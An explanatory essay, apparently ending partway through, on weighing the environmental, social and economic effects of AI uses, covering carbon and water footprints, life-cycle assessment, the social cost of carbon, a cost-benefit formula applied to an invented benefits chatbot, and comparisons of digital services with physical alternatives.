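# Weighing the environmental, social and economic effects of AI uses

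## What a carbon figure leaves out

Assessing a use of artificial intelligence (AI) means working out how it affects the environment, people and the economy, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Each assessment should cover one use case, which is a particular task done with AI for particular people, such as translating a document or reading a mammogram. One model can serve thousands of use cases, and no single assessment will fit them all. But most published figures on AI's effects concern the environment, and most of those concern energy and carbon.

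A carbon footprint is the quantity of greenhouse gases that an activity causes to be emitted. It is usually measured in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. An AI use causes emissions at the power stations that supply the data centre and in the factories that make its chips and servers. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that a 400-token reply (about a page of text) from the company's assistant causes 1.14 g of CO2e emissions. *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials* compares this to the emissions from about ten seconds of a YouTube clip in the United States.

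This number can help someone choose between two models for the same job, but not decide whether the job is worth doing. The reply emits 1.14 g whether it explains a drug interaction to a nurse or adds filler to a fake hotel review. The figure also leaves out any change in emissions that the reply leads to. Helping a household insulate its loft would probably save far more than 1.14 g, and helping a company find oil would probably add far more.

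The effects of AI use that matter are environmental, economic and social. Environmental effects include emissions, the water that data centres evaporate for cooling, and the mining of metals for chips. Economic effects include time saved, output and earnings. In an experiment with 453 professionals, those who had ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time, and among 5,172 customer-support agents, AI assistance raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% (both cited in Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). Social effects concern health, fairness, trust and daily life around the infrastructure. In West London, some housing developers learned from 2022 that they might wait until 2037 for an electricity connection, and one of several reasons was that data centres had taken up much of the local grid capacity.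 These categories overlap. For example, freelancers in occupations exposed to text and image generators lost work and pay after those tools came out, which is an economic loss to them and also a social problem if the loss falls mostly on people with few other resources.

Effects also differ in how far from the computer they arise. Kaack and colleagues (2022) set out three levels for greenhouse gas emissions. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) extends these levels to other environmental effects and to effects on people's lives.

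- Computing-related effects come from building and running AI: the electricity for training a model and for inference (running the trained model to answer a request), the manufacture and scrapping of hardware, and the often precarious piecework of people who label training data.
- Application-level effects are the immediate results of a particular use. AI on a farm may change how much water and pesticide the farmer uses, and also who has work there.
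- Systemic effects are the wider changes in behaviour, markets and institutions that follow. Self-driving cars might entrench private motoring at the expense of lower-carbon transport. Better-targeted advertising may get people to buy more. A rebound effect, extra consumption that an efficiency gain causes, can cancel part or all of the expected saving.

Systemic effects are the hardest to measure, but they need not be small. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) models economy-wide emissions of the same order as those from computing itself. Environmental, social and economic effects at three levels make nine categories, and the usual carbon figure covers part of one, the environmental effects of computing.

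### One page of text

Four concepts from economics and industrial ecology make it possible to fill in the other boxes with some discipline. A page of prose, which either a person or a chatbot could write, is enough to illustrate all four. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) concludes that AI emits between 130 and 1,500 times less CO2e per page than a human writer.

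Any such comparison needs a functional unit, a fixed amount of service on which to compare the alternatives. Tomlinson and colleagues use one page of 250 words. For a heating system, *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (Ligozat, Bugeau and colleagues, 2021) suggests heating one square metre to 20°C for a year. The unit also has to include quality for the comparison to be meaningful. Tomlinson and colleagues state that they assume the AI's page is good enough for the purpose, and they leave out revision because both kinds of draft need it. That assumption is generous, because a page that takes three prompts and a rewrite is a different unit from one that the reader can use at once.

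Life-cycle assessment estimates the environmental effects of a unit from raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. Two international standards, ISO 14040 and 14044, divide the work into four steps. The assessor first sets the goal, the functional unit and what to count, then lists the materials, energy and emissions that flow in and out at each stage. The assessor next translates those flows into effects such as warming or water depletion, and finally interprets the result and tests how much it depends on weak data.

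Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, give a formula for AI models. In words:

footprint per unit = running the model once + a share of making the hardware + a share of experiments and training

The hardware share depends on how much of the hardware's working life the job uses. The training share is the total footprint of experiments and training divided by the number of requests the model will ever serve. With Tomlinson and colleagues' figures for an early ChatGPT, a page comes to 0.38 g for running the query, 0.03 g for making the server and 1.84 g for training, a little over 2 g in all.

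Most of that figure comes from training, and the training share depends on a guess that there are ten million queries a day and a new training run every month, which spreads 552 tonnes over 300 million queries. With ten times as many queries, the training share would be 0.18 g per query. Fernandez and colleagues point out that as use grows, the footprint per request approaches that of processing the request alone. They also warn against comparing the figures that companies such as OpenAI and Google publish for a single request, because it is unclear whether the companies mean the same kind of request. Estimates of AI's water use differ by orders of magnitude, partly because some researchers include the water that power stations use and others leave it out.

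Whether the 2 g is a net increase or part of a saving depends on the counterfactual, what would have happened without AI. Ligozat and colleagues define the net effect as the life-cycle assessment of the task with AI minus that of the task without it. For the human page, Tomlinson and colleagues took a US resident's average yearly emissions, 15 tonnes, and counted the share for the fifty minutes spent writing, about 1,400 g. (For a resident of India, the figure is 180 g.) But those 15 tonnes include emissions from the writer's home, food and car, which continue even if a chatbot writes the page. Using the chatbot might avoid only the laptop's emissions, 27 g. So the saving is about 1,400 g if all the writer's emissions count and about 25 g if only the laptop's do. If nobody would have written the page without AI, using it adds 2 g of emissions.

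Dividing a person's emissions by the hour is a legitimate accounting method, but it does not show what changes when someone switches to AI. A fair comparison also applies it to both sides. As Tomlinson and colleagues note, a US resident who spends a minute typing the prompt adds 30 g to the AI side. That would cut the gap to a factor of about 44, before counting any time spent editing.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. A subscriber to the chatbot pays something towards the electricity and the chips, but unless a carbon tax applies, nobody in the transaction pays for the warming from those 2 g. Economists price such damage with the social cost of carbon, the estimated money value of the harm from one more tonne. The writer who loses the commission is a harder case. Economists usually treat the lost fee as a transfer,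 since the client saves what the writer loses, so it drops out of the total even though the writer still loses the income. Tomlinson and colleagues state that their emissions figures leave out professional displacement, legality and rebound effects. Marciniak argues that anyone deciding on an AI investment should compare it with realistic alternatives by its full social return, and a private return leaves out all of these effects.

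### Carbon, water and metals

AI has several kinds of environmental effect, and a carbon figure covers only one. Mistral AI's life-cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2 uses three measures. The company worked on the assessment with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it.

| Measure | Total, January 2025 | One 400-token reply | Share from training and running the model | Share from making, moving and scrapping servers |
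|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes CO2e | 1.14 g | 85.5% | 11% |
| Water | 281,000 m³ | 45 mL | 91% | 5% |
| Materials | 660 kg antimony equivalent | 0.16 mg | 29% | 61% |

The shares come from *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials*. Mistral AI's wording doesn't make clear whether the totals cover training alone or also 18 months of use. The Decoder reports in *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* that they cover both, which seems more likely, but readers can't work out a training share per reply.

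The company calls the study a first approximation, partly because nobody has made a reliable inventory of what goes into a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. Estimates of hardware's share of emissions therefore vary widely: about 1% in the page example, 11% for Mistral AI, and 30–50% in many of the studies that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed. Another reason is that few people have studied the question. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, observe that most published estimates concentrate on the electricity for computing and disclose little about manufacture or water.

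Cleaner electricity would lower the carbon figure but do little to reduce the depletion of materials, because three-fifths of that depletion comes from the servers themselves. Keeping the servers in use longer would probably do more, but someone who saw only the carbon row would miss this. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) found the same division in a longer list of 16 environmental effects from training BLOOM, an open language model. The use phase, which consumes a lot of electricity, caused 96% of the contribution to climate change, while manufacturing the hardware caused 85% of the depletion of minerals and metals.

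Adding the raw numbers in the three rows would not give a meaningful total, since the result would change if the water were given in litres. Each row is already a weighted sum, but its weights have some physical basis. CO2e weights each gas by its warming over 100 years. The materials unit weights each metal by how fast people extract it relative to estimated reserves, compared with antimony, a scarce metal. In Mistral AI's figures, a kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kg of antimony and a kilogram of copper as 0.000000161 kg, so gold counts nearly 15 million times as much as copper. There is no comparable physical basis for weighting warming against water depletion. Anyone who adds them has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, which Ligozat and colleagues, following a standard textbook, regard as an ethical choice with no scientific answer. Their own formula therefore gives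 a separate number for each kind of effect.

Life-cycle assessors can measure some environmental effects in a common unit. *BIRDS* (2026), a study of how running language models affects biodiversity, expresses several kinds of pollution in species-years, the loss of species added up over time. This unit allows the damage that acid rain and toxic waste do to ecosystems to be compared, but it doesn't measure the harm to people who run short of water.

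Water use also matters far more in a dry place, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect wherever it is emitted. In February 2024, as Marciniak recounts, a Chilean environmental court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre at Cerrillos and required the assessment to cover how climate change would affect the Santiago aquifer. Google withdrew the design and announced a new one with air cooling. Carbon emissions and water use often fall together because, as *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the same electricity drives both. At Cerrillos they may well not, since air cooling usually takes more electricity than evaporative cooling. The new design could therefore look worse on a carbon figure alone, even though it spared the aquifer.

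### Why most environmental studies are favourable

Research covers the nine boxes very unevenly. Luna Carmeno and colleagues screened 6,655 records published from 2010 through 2024 and kept 1,291 studies. Of these, 523 concern the environment and 768 concern human well-being, which in their review includes both social and economic effects, from health to income. Among the environmental studies, 72% are about energy use or carbon dioxide, fewer than 5% address water, and only 11% consider systemic effects. 82% are positive about AI's effect on the environment, and 8% are negative.

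That 82% counts papers by their overall tone, which the reviewers had to judge. A paper on one well-run building counts as much as a paper on all the world's data centres.

The choice of subject explains much of the optimism. About 58% of the environmental studies deal with particular applications, and 92% of those are positive, compared with 69% of studies of computing and 53% of studies of systemic effects. If the studies were spread evenly over the three levels, about 71% would be positive. The mix of levels therefore accounts for part of the result, but the choice of applications probably accounts for more, because researchers tend to pick applications designed to help the environment, such as smart electricity grids. An engineer who builds a grid controller can publish the energy it saves, while a firm that uses AI to sell more flights has no reason to publish a study of the environmental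 effects. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found no study that explicitly assessed whether AI reinforces high-emission sectors such as fossil fuels.

Many of the papers behind the 69% for computing report efficiency improvements. Building and running AI can only consume resources, but a more efficient way to train a model counts as a positive result even though the training still produces emissions.

Studies of AI applications have also tended to report the environmental savings but omit the harms. In 2021, Ligozat and colleagues reviewed papers that a widely cited survey had listed as ways for machine learning to tackle climate change. About half contained no environmental evaluation, and none took the AI's own footprint into account. Nature and People Foundation's *AI and Environment* (2026) reports that there is still no recognised framework for checking claimed benefits against the computing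 they require, and that no country demands environmental disclosure specific to AI. Carbone 4 proposes that technology companies disclose a "green share" of their customers, arguing that the activities AI encourages can themselves produce high emissions.

The favourable studies could all be right about the applications they examined, since an application designed to save energy may well do so. But they are poor evidence about ordinary AI uses designed without the environment in mind.

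Well-being studies are split almost evenly, with 44% positive and 46% negative. Researchers mostly expect good effects on income and health, and bad ones on inequality, social cohesion and employment. The contrast with environmental studies is partly due to the researchers' disciplines. Engineers and computer scientists write most of the environmental studies and look at immediate gains, while many who study well-being come from sociology and look at society over decades. Only 1% of well-being studies cover the supply chain, and 28% are quantitative, compared with 62% of environmental studies. Anyone weighing a use's human benefits against its carbon emissions will therefore often have to rely on qualitative arguments for the benefits, even when the emissions have been measured.

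## Putting every effect in dollars: a formula from Stanford

Cost-benefit analysis expresses gains and losses in money and compares the totals. It could set the benefits of an AI use against its emissions, provided someone can put a believable price on both. Peter Henderson, Lauren Gillespie and Dan Jurafsky proposed a formula of this kind in their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report from Stanford University. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many different tasks. The formula is the report's Equation 7:

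V(M) = S(M) − C(M) − E(M) − O(M)

M is the model, and every term is an amount in dollars.

- V is the model's overall value.
- S is its net social benefit plus any environmental benefit. Better healthcare, less poverty and closer monitoring of ecosystems would all raise it.
- C is the social cost of the carbon that its energy use releases.
- E is the cost of the energy itself. The chapter gives the average US household price in April 2021, 13.76 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), and suggests adding the cost of extra strain on the grid.
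- O is the cost of other environmental damage, such as emissions and toxic waste from chip factories, and any climate damage that C leaves out.

If V is negative, Henderson, Gillespie and Jurafsky advise developers to consider a more efficient model, or not to deploy one at all. They want developers to cut emissions before calculating V, for example by training where electricity is clean, and to check whether a simpler method would do about as much good.

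The formula has no separate term for harm to people. Assessors have to deduct wrong answers, lost jobs and breaches of privacy from S, and will leave them out if they overlook the word "net". They also have to deduct servers and salaries from S, because E covers only energy. Otherwise, the formula will make services that use little energy but cost a lot to run look better than they are.

The equation is meant for a whole model over its lifetime, because training is a large cost at the start. In the chapter's example, BERT (an early language model from Google) starts to save energy, compared with training a new model for each task, after about 80 tasks. To assess a single use, M can stand for that use, with a share of the training costs included. Henderson and his co-authors expect some terms to vary by orders of magnitude between methods. They care more about developers noticing each effect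 and its relative size than about getting the dollar amounts right.

### What a tonne of carbon costs

C is the number of tonnes emitted multiplied by the social cost of carbon. *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Prest, 2026) explains how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced its 2023 estimates of that cost. The agency started with about 10,000 scenarios for population, economic output and emissions up to the year 2300. A climate model calculated temperatures and sea levels in each scenario twice, once with an extra pulse of carbon dioxide and once without. Other models put a dollar value on the harm from the extra carbon dioxide, including deaths from heat, lost crops, higher energy use and flooded coasts. The EPA then converted these future losses to present values and took the average.

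That conversion is called discounting, and it matters a lot because the damage continues for centuries. At a discount rate of 2% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today. At 1.5% it counts as $23, and at 2.5% as $8. The EPA's method is more complicated because its rates vary with economic growth, but the effect is similar. The EPA estimates the damage from a tonne emitted in 2026 at $133 with a near-term rate of 2.5%, $215 with 2% and $365 with 1.5%, all in 2020 dollars.

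Published estimates range much more widely. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 of them from 147 studies. The mean was $132 a tonne and the median $39, because a few very high estimates pulled up the mean. Discounting explained more of the variation than any other choice. Giving more weight to losses that fall on poorer people more than doubled the estimates on average.

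Moore and colleagues also surveyed the researchers behind these studies, who thought the published estimates were too low overall. Reweighting the estimates to fit these experts' views on models and discount rates gave a mean of $283, with a 5–95% range of $32 to $874. The $283 therefore rests partly on the opinions of people who produce such estimates, though they also know the models' gaps best.

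Some of those gaps are large. Eos' *With the Ocean Included, the Social Cost of Carbon Doubles* reports that adding damage to corals, mangroves, fisheries and seaports raised an existing model's estimate from $51 to $97. The EPA's figures still omit wildfires and biodiversity loss, among other things, so more complete figures would probably be higher.

The Heritage Foundation's *Social Cost of Carbon*, by contrast, takes the spread as evidence that the models are unreliable and open to manipulation, and argues that regulators shouldn't use them. The US government now takes a similar view. The EPA withdrew its estimates in March 2025, and in May the White House told federal agencies to stop using the social cost of carbon unless the law requires it. According to Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025), the White House expected "few to none" of the agencies' decisions to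 need the calculation. But at least 15 US states have used the figure in some form, and Canada and Germany have adopted versions of the EPA's method.

The critics are right that an analyst can nearly triple the price by choosing a different discount rate. Whether this matters depends on the decision. Prest gives the example of three building upgrades that provide the same service. Option A costs $400 and emits two tonnes, B costs $500 and emits one, and C costs $800 and emits none. At $190 a tonne, B is cheapest at $690, against $780 for A and $800 for C. A is cheapest if carbon costs less than $100 a tonne, B between $100 and $300, and C above $300. The cheapest option is therefore A at the median published estimate, B at the EPA's central estimate and C at the EPA's highest. An official who saw only one of these estimates would not know that the others lead to different choices.

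Prest also warns against applying the price of carbon dioxide to other gases through CO2e. The EPA's central dollar estimate for a tonne of methane is about ten times its estimate for a tonne of carbon dioxide, but the usual CO2e conversion counts a tonne of methane as nearly thirty tonnes of carbon dioxide. The discrepancy matters little where carbon dioxide makes up most of the emissions, as it does in most electricity generation.

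### A chatbot for benefits claimants

An invented example shows how the terms compare in size. Suppose a public agency runs a chatbot that answers 10 million questions a year about welfare benefits. Each answer uses 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, which adds up to 3,000 kWh a year. The power stations emit 0.4 kg of CO2e per kWh, slightly more than the US average that Prest uses. The answer saves the user ten minutes in 5% of cases, with time valued at $15 an hour. In 1% of cases the answer is wrong and costs the user $100, perhaps because they miss a payment.

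| Effect | Calculation | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved (in S) | 500,000 answers × $2.50 | +$1,250,000 |
| Wrong answers (in S) | 100,000 answers × $100 | −$10,000,000 |
| Carbon (C) | 1.2 tonnes × $200 | −$240 |
| Electricity (E) | 3,000 kWh × $0.12 | −$360 |
| Total (V), with O left at zero | | −$8,750,600 |

The chatbot does far more harm than good, and almost none of the harm is environmental. To find the error rate at which it breaks even, divide everything by the number of questions. The average question brings 12.5 cents of saved time and costs 0.006 cents in electricity and carbon. If r is the share of wrong answers, V is zero when

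r × $100 = $0.125 − $0.00006

which gives an error rate of about 0.125%, or one wrong answer in 800. At 1%, the chatbot is wrong eight times too often.

Uncertainty about the cost of carbon hardly affects this result. Across the whole range of $32 to $874 a tonne, the carbon cost goes from $38 to $1,049, a difference of about the cost of ten wrong answers. Carbon would have to cost more than $1 million a tonne to cancel out the time saved. Including the missing term O would probably not change the result much either. With the 1.14 g per reply that Mistral AI reported for its own assistant, the footprint would be 11.4 tonnes and the carbon cost $2,280, but the break-even error rate would still round to 0.125%.

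An agency that tried to improve this chatbot by using a smaller model could easily make things worse. It might do better to use more electricity, for example by running a second pass to check every answer. If that doubled the energy use, the extra electricity and carbon would cost $600 a year. Preventing six wrong answers out of ten million would cover that cost.

The table doesn't account for what would happen without the chatbot, though. Claimants might ring a helpline instead, and helplines make mistakes too. If the helpline gives wrong answers 0.9% of the time, and each one costs the caller as much as a chatbot error, the chatbot raises the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The extra loss is then $1 million, and V becomes a gain of $249,400. The agency can't tell whether its chatbot is worth running until it measures how often the helpline is wrong.

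Carbon and energy matter much more when choosing between two models that do the same job equally well, because the benefits are the same and only the costs differ. Henderson, Gillespie and Jurafsky estimate that switching a large commercial translation service to a slightly more efficient model could save between 78 and 12,768 kg of CO2e a day, depending on the electricity grid. At $200 a tonne, that is between $16 and about $2,550 a day.

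### Counting the same damage twice

Adding terms only works if they don't overlap, and C and E often do. Suppose the power company pays a carbon tax of $50 a tonne and passes it all on to customers. Then $60 of the chatbot's $360 electricity bill is carbon tax, but C is already $240 for the damage from the same 1.2 tonnes. Adding the two figures gives $600, which is $60 too much.

The assessor can take the tax out of E, leaving $300 for electricity and $240 for carbon, or subtract it from C, leaving $360 and $180. Both give $540. The total excludes the $60 because it is a transfer from the agency to the government. If the tax were $200 a tonne, the electricity price would already include the full social cost of carbon, so C should be zero.

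O can also overlap with C. Henderson, Gillespie and Jurafsky guard against this by restricting O to climate effects that the social cost of carbon doesn't already include, such as species extinction or emissions from thawing permafrost. What belongs in O therefore depends on which estimate the assessor uses for C. Someone who switches from the $51 estimate to the $97 one has to remove coral reef damage from O. Emissions from chip factories could also be counted twice. A life-cycle footprint already includes them, so an assessor who uses one for C should not add them again in O.

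Benefits can overlap too. The amount claimants would pay for the chatbot presumably reflects the time it saves them, so adding both amounts to S would exaggerate the chatbot's value. This mistake is probably more tempting than the others, since people who want a project to go ahead have a reason to list every benefit they can think of.

### Starting from business as usual

*The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI* (Bashir, Donti and colleagues, 2024) also calls for weighing benefits against costs, but it focuses more on the comparison than on the total. It outlines three elements of an assessment.

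The assessor first sets the scope, including the unit of analysis, the region and the period, which should be short because the technology changes quickly. The assessor then defines the baseline, which is how people did the task before generative AI, and scenarios with different models or hardware. The assessment also needs an inventory of data on energy, water, materials and the results of the application.

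Their main illustration compares an ordinary Google search with an imaginary AI search model. The unit of comparison is the result of one search, and the computing costs of both systems cover the full life cycle. To compare the benefits, the assessor can either give both systems the same number of queries and compare the quality of the answers, or count how many queries each needs to reach a given quality. This choice could decide the outcome. An AI search that uses three times the energy per query looks wasteful by the first method, but if it finds in one query what otherwise takes five, it uses less energy by the second.

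Bashir and colleagues also include effects on jobs, land and competition for electricity. They warn against scaling up from a few favourable case studies, which earlier research on digital technology often did. They recommend combining numbers with qualitative judgements, and acknowledge the limits of putting money values on the wider effects. Their illustration is a plan for an assessment and contains no figures, so nobody can yet say how well it works.

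An assessor who took this approach to the benefits chatbot would have started with the helpline and so included the missing counterfactual. But the assessor could still finish with a long list of effects and no rule for deciding. The Stanford formula provides a rule but gives little help in estimating S, by far the largest term in the example. It seems sensible to use the Bashir framework to work out what changes and the formula to add up the effects that can reasonably be priced.

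### Whose values go into the sum

Lucivero (2024), in *AI and environmental sustainability*, objects that such sums depend on value judgements that the numbers tend to hide. She accepts that cost-benefit analysis is valuable where people can readily agree on money values, but argues that with AI they often disagree about what counts as a benefit at all. They would have to decide, for example, how much a messaging service is worth compared with online shopping or the storage of health records, and whether to accept the same environmental harm for AI that improves lives in poor countries as for AI that patrols the borders of rich ones. The answers also depend on whose lives the analyst considers. A service that processes health data is worth more in a country where clinics already use computers, and the people most vulnerable to climate change currently gain least from digital technology.

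Even the small chatbot example involves several of these judgements. Valuing time at $15 an hour treats all claimants alike, whereas using their wages would make a lawyer's ten minutes worth more than a cleaner's. The $100 for a wrong answer is an average, which could cover many trivial mistakes and a few that leave a family unable to pay its rent.

The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. At the break-even error rate, 500,000 answers each save someone $2.50 worth of time, and about 12,500 answers each cost someone $100. V is zero, so under the formula this is no better or worse than having no chatbot. The winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but the formula doesn't require them to.

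Henderson and his co-authors foresaw part of this objection. They suggest treating V as a distribution across the population and expect designers to do much more to reduce harm if the benefits go to one group and the damage to another. Economists can also give more weight to poor people's losses. If those who receive wrong answers are poorer than the rest, and each dollar they lose counts double, the break-even rate falls to one wrong answer in 1,600. But someone still has to choose the weight, because data about chatbots can't show which weight is right.

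Cost-benefit analysis can therefore fairly be accused of hiding value judgements when only a total is published. The charge is much weaker when a table states the assumptions, because anyone who dislikes the $15 can change it and recalculate the total. But publishing the assumptions doesn't settle who gets to choose them. An agency that wants to launch a chatbot will usually decide the dollar value of a mistake, and the claimants harmed by mistakes may never see the table. Lucivero wants public discussion of who benefits from AI and who bears the burdens, which would at least give claimants a say.

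### When there is no common unit

A deeper objection is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure them without losing what matters about them. Lucivero mentions the health of people who work at informal dumps for electronic waste as hard to compare with AI's other harms and benefits. This is a different problem from uncertainty. Researchers with better data could find out how often a chatbot is wrong, but they can't discover how many saved minutes are worth one case of lung disease if there is no fact about it.

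Philosophers use a small improvement to test for this. Suppose a council has to choose between protecting a wetland and opening a clinic, and thinks neither is better. If the two were exactly equal in value, adding $100 to the clinic's budget should make the clinic the better choice, but few people would think it does. So it seems the options were not equal to begin with, even though neither was better, which is hard to explain if both can be ranked on a single scale. A defender of cost-benefit analysis can answer that the council is just unsure how the options compare, and the test doesn't rule this out.

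Some economists have tried to answer the objection by assuming in their models that extra income can only partly replace natural systems. This assumption raises the social cost of carbon by roughly half in the studies that Moore and colleagues reviewed. It seems more realistic than assuming that enough consumer goods could make up for a dead reef, but it still puts a price on the reef.

The usual reply is that refusing to price an effect doesn't avoid the trade-off. Suppose the agency launches its chatbot with an error rate of 0.2% and doesn't try to value anything. It still accepts 20,000 wrong answers in return for 500,000 time savings. Even if it says the two can't be measured on the same scale, it has accepted one claimant losing $100 for every 25 who save ten minutes. Leaving an effect out of a sum also gives the same total as valuing it at zero.

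A US court used this reasoning in 2007. Regulators had set fuel economy standards without valuing the reduction in carbon emissions, arguing that the estimates varied too much. According to Prest, the court answered that the value was "certainly not zero", even though there was a range. The White House revived the argument from uncertainty in 2025. Lisa Friedman reports that Jeffrey Clark, the official behind its memo, cited doubts about whether human activity is changing the climate. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped introduce the social cost of carbon into US policy, replied that federal decisions would now depend on "feelings, not facts".

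The same dispute has spread to air pollution. In January 2026, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) recorded that the EPA would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, because its earlier figures had given "false precision". Planet Detroit reports that W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's methods for valuing health risks, said the plan values expected lives saved at zero. The EPA told Good Morning America that it would still consider lives saved when setting limits.

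That answer is coherent in principle, since officials can consider deaths without converting them to dollars. But if the costs to industry are in dollars and the deaths aren't, the costs will probably get more attention. Giving an honest range of dollar values for the deaths would avoid false precision better than giving no value.

The reply therefore succeeds as an argument against leaving an effect out, but it is a much weaker argument for putting everything in dollars. A decision shows only a limit on what someone was willing to accept, and the limits from different decisions may be inconsistent. People also choose between careers or friends without having a common measure for them, so making a choice doesn't prove that such a measure exists. Lucivero can accept the argument against leaving effects out, and she writes that failing to tackle AI's environmental and social costs amounts to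 accepting them.

Other methods can also account for unpriced effects. Multi-criteria analysis, for instance, scores options on several criteria and can set minimum requirements for some of them. The agency could price the chatbot's electricity, carbon and saved time, and still refuse to launch it if more than one answer in 2,000 would cause a claimant to lose benefits, regardless of the dollar total.

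## Comparing a service with what it replaces: streaming, e-books and AI translation

Counting the helpline's own mistakes made the benefits chatbot look far less harmful. Energy comparisons depend just as much on the alternative. Europe Economics' *Impact of Growth of Data Centres on Energy Consumption* (2025), a study for the UK energy department, compares three digital services with physical ones: streaming a film with playing a Blu-ray disc, an e-book with a printed paperback, and AI translation with a human translator. The department wanted to know how far savings elsewhere offset the electricity that data centres use.

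### Holding the service constant

Europe Economics counts the electricity that each way of providing a service needs for a fixed functional unit. The units are watching a two-hour film twice in five years, reading a 90,000-word novel twice in 15 years, and translating one 50,000-word document.

On the digital side, the study includes the data centre, the network and the user's device. It calculates the data centre's energy use by multiplying the amount of each process (such as gigabytes stored or calculations by an AI model) by the energy needed per unit. In the central case, it adds 30% for cooling, lighting and other overheads. For AI uses, it also includes a small share of the model's training. On the physical side, a disc or book needs materials, manufacture, packaging, warehousing, transport and a shop, and the disc also needs a player and a television. A translator needs part of an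 office.

| Service | Digital version | UK-made alternative | Imported alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a film twice | 1.05 kWh | 1.13 kWh | 0.66 kWh |
| Reading a novel twice | 0.003 kWh | 5.16 kWh | 0.60 kWh |
| Translating 50,000 words | 0.006 kWh | 62.79 kWh | – |

These central estimates cover only electricity used in the UK. Including gas and diesel would raise them to 1.23 kWh for the UK-made disc and 6.96 kWh for the UK-printed book.

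Cheap translation leads people to translate more, and a translator with free time may do other work. Both use electricity, but Europe Economics deliberately leaves them out to separate the direct effect of switching to a digital service from the extra energy use that comes with economic growth. The results therefore show whether the digital version needs less electricity for the same job, but not whether the country will use less electricity overall.

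The inputs are rough. Where Europe Economics found no source for a number, it asked ChatGPT for a reasonable one. Its follow-up study, *Impact of Growth of Data Centres on Energy Consumption* (2026), uses a figure 400 times lower for the energy a data centre needs to take in a gigabyte of data. That change would barely affect the three results, but it shows how uncertain such figures can be. The 7% gap between streaming and the UK-made disc means very little, since the estimates range from 0.65 to 1.67 kWh for streaming and from 0.77 to 1.69 kWh for the disc. The translation gap is so large that such errors probably don't matter.

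### Why the imported disc wins

Streaming's 1.05 kWh consists of 0.40 for the television, 0.37 for the network and 0.27 for the data centre. The UK-made disc uses 0.40 for the television, 0.16 for the player, and 0.57 for making, storing and selling it. For an imported disc, the last figure drops to 0.10 kWh because it covers only the British warehouse and shop.

But a German factory presumably needs about as much electricity as a British one to make the same disc, and adding that electricity back brings the total to 1.13 kWh again. If a British factory closed and the shops bought German discs, the UK would appear to save 0.47 kWh per disc, but there would be no saving globally, and transport would use a little more diesel.

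The national boundary makes sense for a department planning power stations and cables, because a German factory draws nothing from the British grid. It makes much less sense for climate policy, where an assessor should include the foreign electricity and calculate its emissions using the foreign grid's emissions rate.

Leaving out energy used abroad can also make digital services look better, because a country that imports trained AI models, like one that imports discs, doesn't count the energy used to produce them. In the follow-up, Europe Economics notes that companies more commonly train large AI models abroad, partly because British electricity is expensive, and it also gives results that exclude training.

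The comparison also depends on how the study allocates electricity. Of the network's 0.37 kWh, about 0.35 comes from the home router, which Europe Economics assigns to the film according to the gigabytes streamed. Most households leave the router on all day. If the router would have been on anyway, streaming the film adds only 0.70 kWh, close to the figure for the imported disc.

The e-book's advantage seems more certain, but the study includes the paper and printing of the book and not the manufacture of the e-reader. If an e-reader took 100 kWh to make, it would have to replace about 20 UK-printed books before it saved any electricity. People also share paper books, and one expert Europe Economics interviewed pointed out that the energy per reading falls with every extra reader. An e-book would therefore save less energy by replacing a library copy that 50 people borrow than by replacing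 a new paperback that one person reads twice.

A Blu-ray may not be the right comparison for streaming. The follow-up covers digital services that will drive future growth in data centres rather than "transitions that are already largely complete", which seems a fair description of the move away from discs. It compares streaming with broadcast television and finds that streaming uses more energy, 0.77 kWh against 0.41. Moving everyone in the UK who watches broadcast television through an aerial to streaming could add about 1.8 billion kWh to electricity demand. This is a real decision for the UK, and the Future of TV Distribution Forum has prepared a paper for the government and industry on the energy and carbon effects of keeping terrestrial broadcasting or moving to internet delivery by 2034.

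So the same consultancy, using much the same method, found streaming slightly better than one alternative and clearly worse than another, and neither result is a mistake. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, is developing a standard that should allow objective comparisons between AI and non-AI approaches, according to its *Do we know how to measure AI’s environmental impact?* (2025). Common rules would help assessors decide what to count, but assessors will still have to find out what people would otherwise have done.

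### What happens to the translator's office

Europe Economics calculates the human translator's electricity in three steps:

- 50,000 words at 500 words an hour take 100 hours, or 13.3 working days.
- An office worker has 15 square metres, and each square metre uses 79.5 kWh a year. Over 253.25 working days, this comes to 4.71 kWh a day.
- 13.3 days at 4.71 kWh a day come to 62.8 kWh.

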